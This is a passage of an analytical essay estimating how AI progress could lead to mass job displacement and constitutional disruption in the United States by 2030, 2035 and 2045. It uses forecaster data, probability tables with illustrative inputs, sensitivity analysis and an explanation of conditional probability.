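### Why better AI moved the job forecasts so little

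Solving a famous problem is strong evidence of what AI can do at its best, but much weaker evidence of how many people it will displace by a given date. OpenAI needed only one correct proof, which a computer could check, and any failed attempts by its agents harmed nobody. The work took 88 hours and several million dollars of computing. But an insurer that replaces its claims department needs the AI to be right nearly every time, and unemployment rises noticeably only when thousands of employers do something similar.

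The same is true of the economists' forecasts. If the events of 2026 raised the chance of the rapid scenario from 14% to 50% and the forecasts for each scenario stayed the same, expected participation in 2030 would fall from 61.0% to about 60.3%, a drop of roughly 2 million people. In a real example, Karger and colleagues found that LEAP's panelists gave the rapid scenario a higher probability in February 2026 than the respondents in their own survey had, but made similar economic forecasts.

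Metaculus forecasters barely changed their employment forecasts while AI was solving those problems. In June 2026 their median forecast was that employment would be 0.8% lower in 2030 than in 2025, and 2.0% lower in 2035. By December the figures were 0.9% and 2.2%, although more people were forecasting by then. If AI stops improving on benchmarks, they expect employment to be 0.7% higher in 2035 than in 2025. Their forecasts imply that continued progress would reduce employment by about 3%, or nearly 5 million jobs.

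Stable forecasts are not necessarily good ones. People who were too slow to notice what AI could do might also be too slow to notice that firms can adopt it faster than they adopted electricity. The mistakes of 2026 don't show that experts are wrong about AI and jobs, but they could be wrong for the same reason if AI agents start handling their own installation and training.

### A worked estimate

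The table below gives a probability for each step of the job-loss route. **All the inputs are illustrative judgments** informed by the evidence on adoption, unrest and government response. Each percentage assumes that all the steps above it have happened by the same date.

| Step | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2035 | By the end of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: AI can do most routine office work as cheaply and reliably as people | 70% | 90% | 95% |
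| Adoption: most large employers give that work to AI | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Displacement: job losses equivalent to 10% unemployment | 40% | 40% | 45% |
| Political reaction: mass unrest, or a serious attempt to break the constitutional rules | 15% | 25% | 30% |
| Government response: it fails, and the country reaches Level 2 or 3 | 20% | 30% | 35% |
| **All five steps** | **0.2%** | **1.6%** | **4.0%** |

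Of the three steps that lead to mass displacement, adoption is the least likely by 2030, because once AI could do the work, firms would probably need at least three years to replace most routine office workers. The political steps also become more likely with time, as savings run out and more chances arise for a triggering event.

The first three rows put the chance of mass displacement at 7% by 2030, 22% by 2035 and 38% by 2045. The 2030 figure lies between the economists' estimate of a few percent and Metaculus's estimate of about 25%. The last two rows imply that, if mass displacement happened, the chance of it leading to radical disruption would be 3% by 2030 and about 10% by 2045. These chances are low partly because the United States kept its constitution through much worse unemployment in the 1930s, but they are above zero because Germany did not keep its constitution in that decade.

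AI could also cause radical disruption without mass layoffs. The next table adds three such routes. The evidence for them is thinner, so the inputs are even rougher:

| Route | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2035 | By the end of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job losses | 0.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Cyberattack | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Executive power beyond the reach of courts and Congress | 0.5% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
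| Overloaded courts and agencies | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| **At least one route** | **1.3%** | **4.5%** | **9.7%** |

The total is one minus the probability that none of the routes happens, assuming the routes are independent. On these inputs, job losses contribute only a small part of the risk before 2030, because there is little time for adoption, unrest and government failure to occur in sequence, but they are the largest single route by 2045.

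History provides a rough comparison. The country has gone *N* = 161 years since the Civil War without a sustained Level 2 or a completed Level 3. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events that have never happened, puts the chance of at least one in the next *n* years at

$$P = \frac{n}{N + n + 1}$$

That gives a risk from all causes of 2.4% by 2030, 5.3% by 2035 and 10.5% by 2045. The rule tends to overstate the risk of rare events because it starts by assuming that very high yearly risks are as plausible as low ones. If it is roughly right for causes other than AI, then under the illustrative estimate AI raises the risk by about half by 2030 and nearly doubles it by 2045.

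### How much the inputs matter

The next table varies all the inputs at once by halving or doubling the odds of every step and every route. For example, a probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3, and doubling those odds to 2 to 3 gives 40%.

| | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2035 | By the end of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job-loss route, odds halved | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Job-loss route, odds doubled | 1.6% | 7.5% | 14% |
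| All routes, odds halved | 0.6% | 1.7% | 3.8% |
| All routes, odds doubled | 3.8% | 13% | 23% |

Modest disagreements at each step therefore lead to a very large disagreement in the final estimate. For 2035, the pessimist's estimate for the job-loss route is more than 30 times the optimist's, although neither makes an extreme assumption at any step.

The job-loss estimate for 2035 depends surprisingly little on AI capability. If that capability were certain instead of 90% likely, the estimate would rise only from 1.6% to 1.8%. If the chance that government fails were 10% instead of 30%, the estimate would fall to 0.5%, and at 60% it would rise to 3.2%. Most of the uncertainty would therefore remain even with a perfect forecast of AI progress, as the economists' disagreements also suggest.

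For 2030, capability matters more. An earlier arrival should raise the adoption figure too, because firms would have three years to adopt a system that arrives in 2027 and no time to adopt one that arrives in late 2030.

### Linked steps

Multiplying the steps is correct only if each probability takes the earlier steps into account. For three steps *A*, *B* and *C*, the rule is

$$P(A, B, C) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(C \mid A, B)$$

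People often multiply *P(A)*, *P(B)* and *P(C)* instead, and the error can be large. If three steps each have a 40% chance, multiplying them as if they were independent gives 6.4%. But suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each step has a 70% chance if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. Each step still has a 40% chance overall, but the chance of all three is the average of 0.7³ and 0.1³, or about 17%, which is almost three times as high.

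Something like this could happen with AI. Very fast progress would make adoption easier, hit many occupations at once and leave Congress less time to respond. The two Millennium problems show how wrong an estimate can be when it assumes independence. At the rate implied by LEAP's 20%, two independent solutions by late November 2026 would have had a chance of about 1 in 800, but both followed from the same rapid improvement in AI.

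Some links work the other way. Congress might respond faster to a sudden shock, as it did in 2020, than to a slow one. Voters who turn against AI early might get restrictions that delay adoption. Extremely productive AI would also give the government more money to spend on displaced workers.

Merely splitting a forecast into more steps can lower the final probability. Five steps with an 80% chance each give 33%, and ten give 11%. A forecaster who keeps adding steps and never treats any as certain can make almost anything look improbable. The usual remedy is to imagine that the earlier steps have happened before judging the next one. Someone who pictures 17 million unemployed people and a deadlocked Congress may give unrest a much higher probability than someone who considers it in the abstract.

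The routes are linked too, but this has the opposite effect on the total. If layoffs, cyberattacks and a president who ignores the courts tend to come in the same years, the routes overlap and the chance of at least one is lower than the table shows. For 2045, that chance could be from 4.0%, if the smaller routes occur only alongside the largest, to 10.0%, if no two occur together. The routes can also make each other more likely, which would raise the individual figures. For instance, a benefits office already overwhelmed by AI-written appeals would be slow to pay people who have just lost their jobs.
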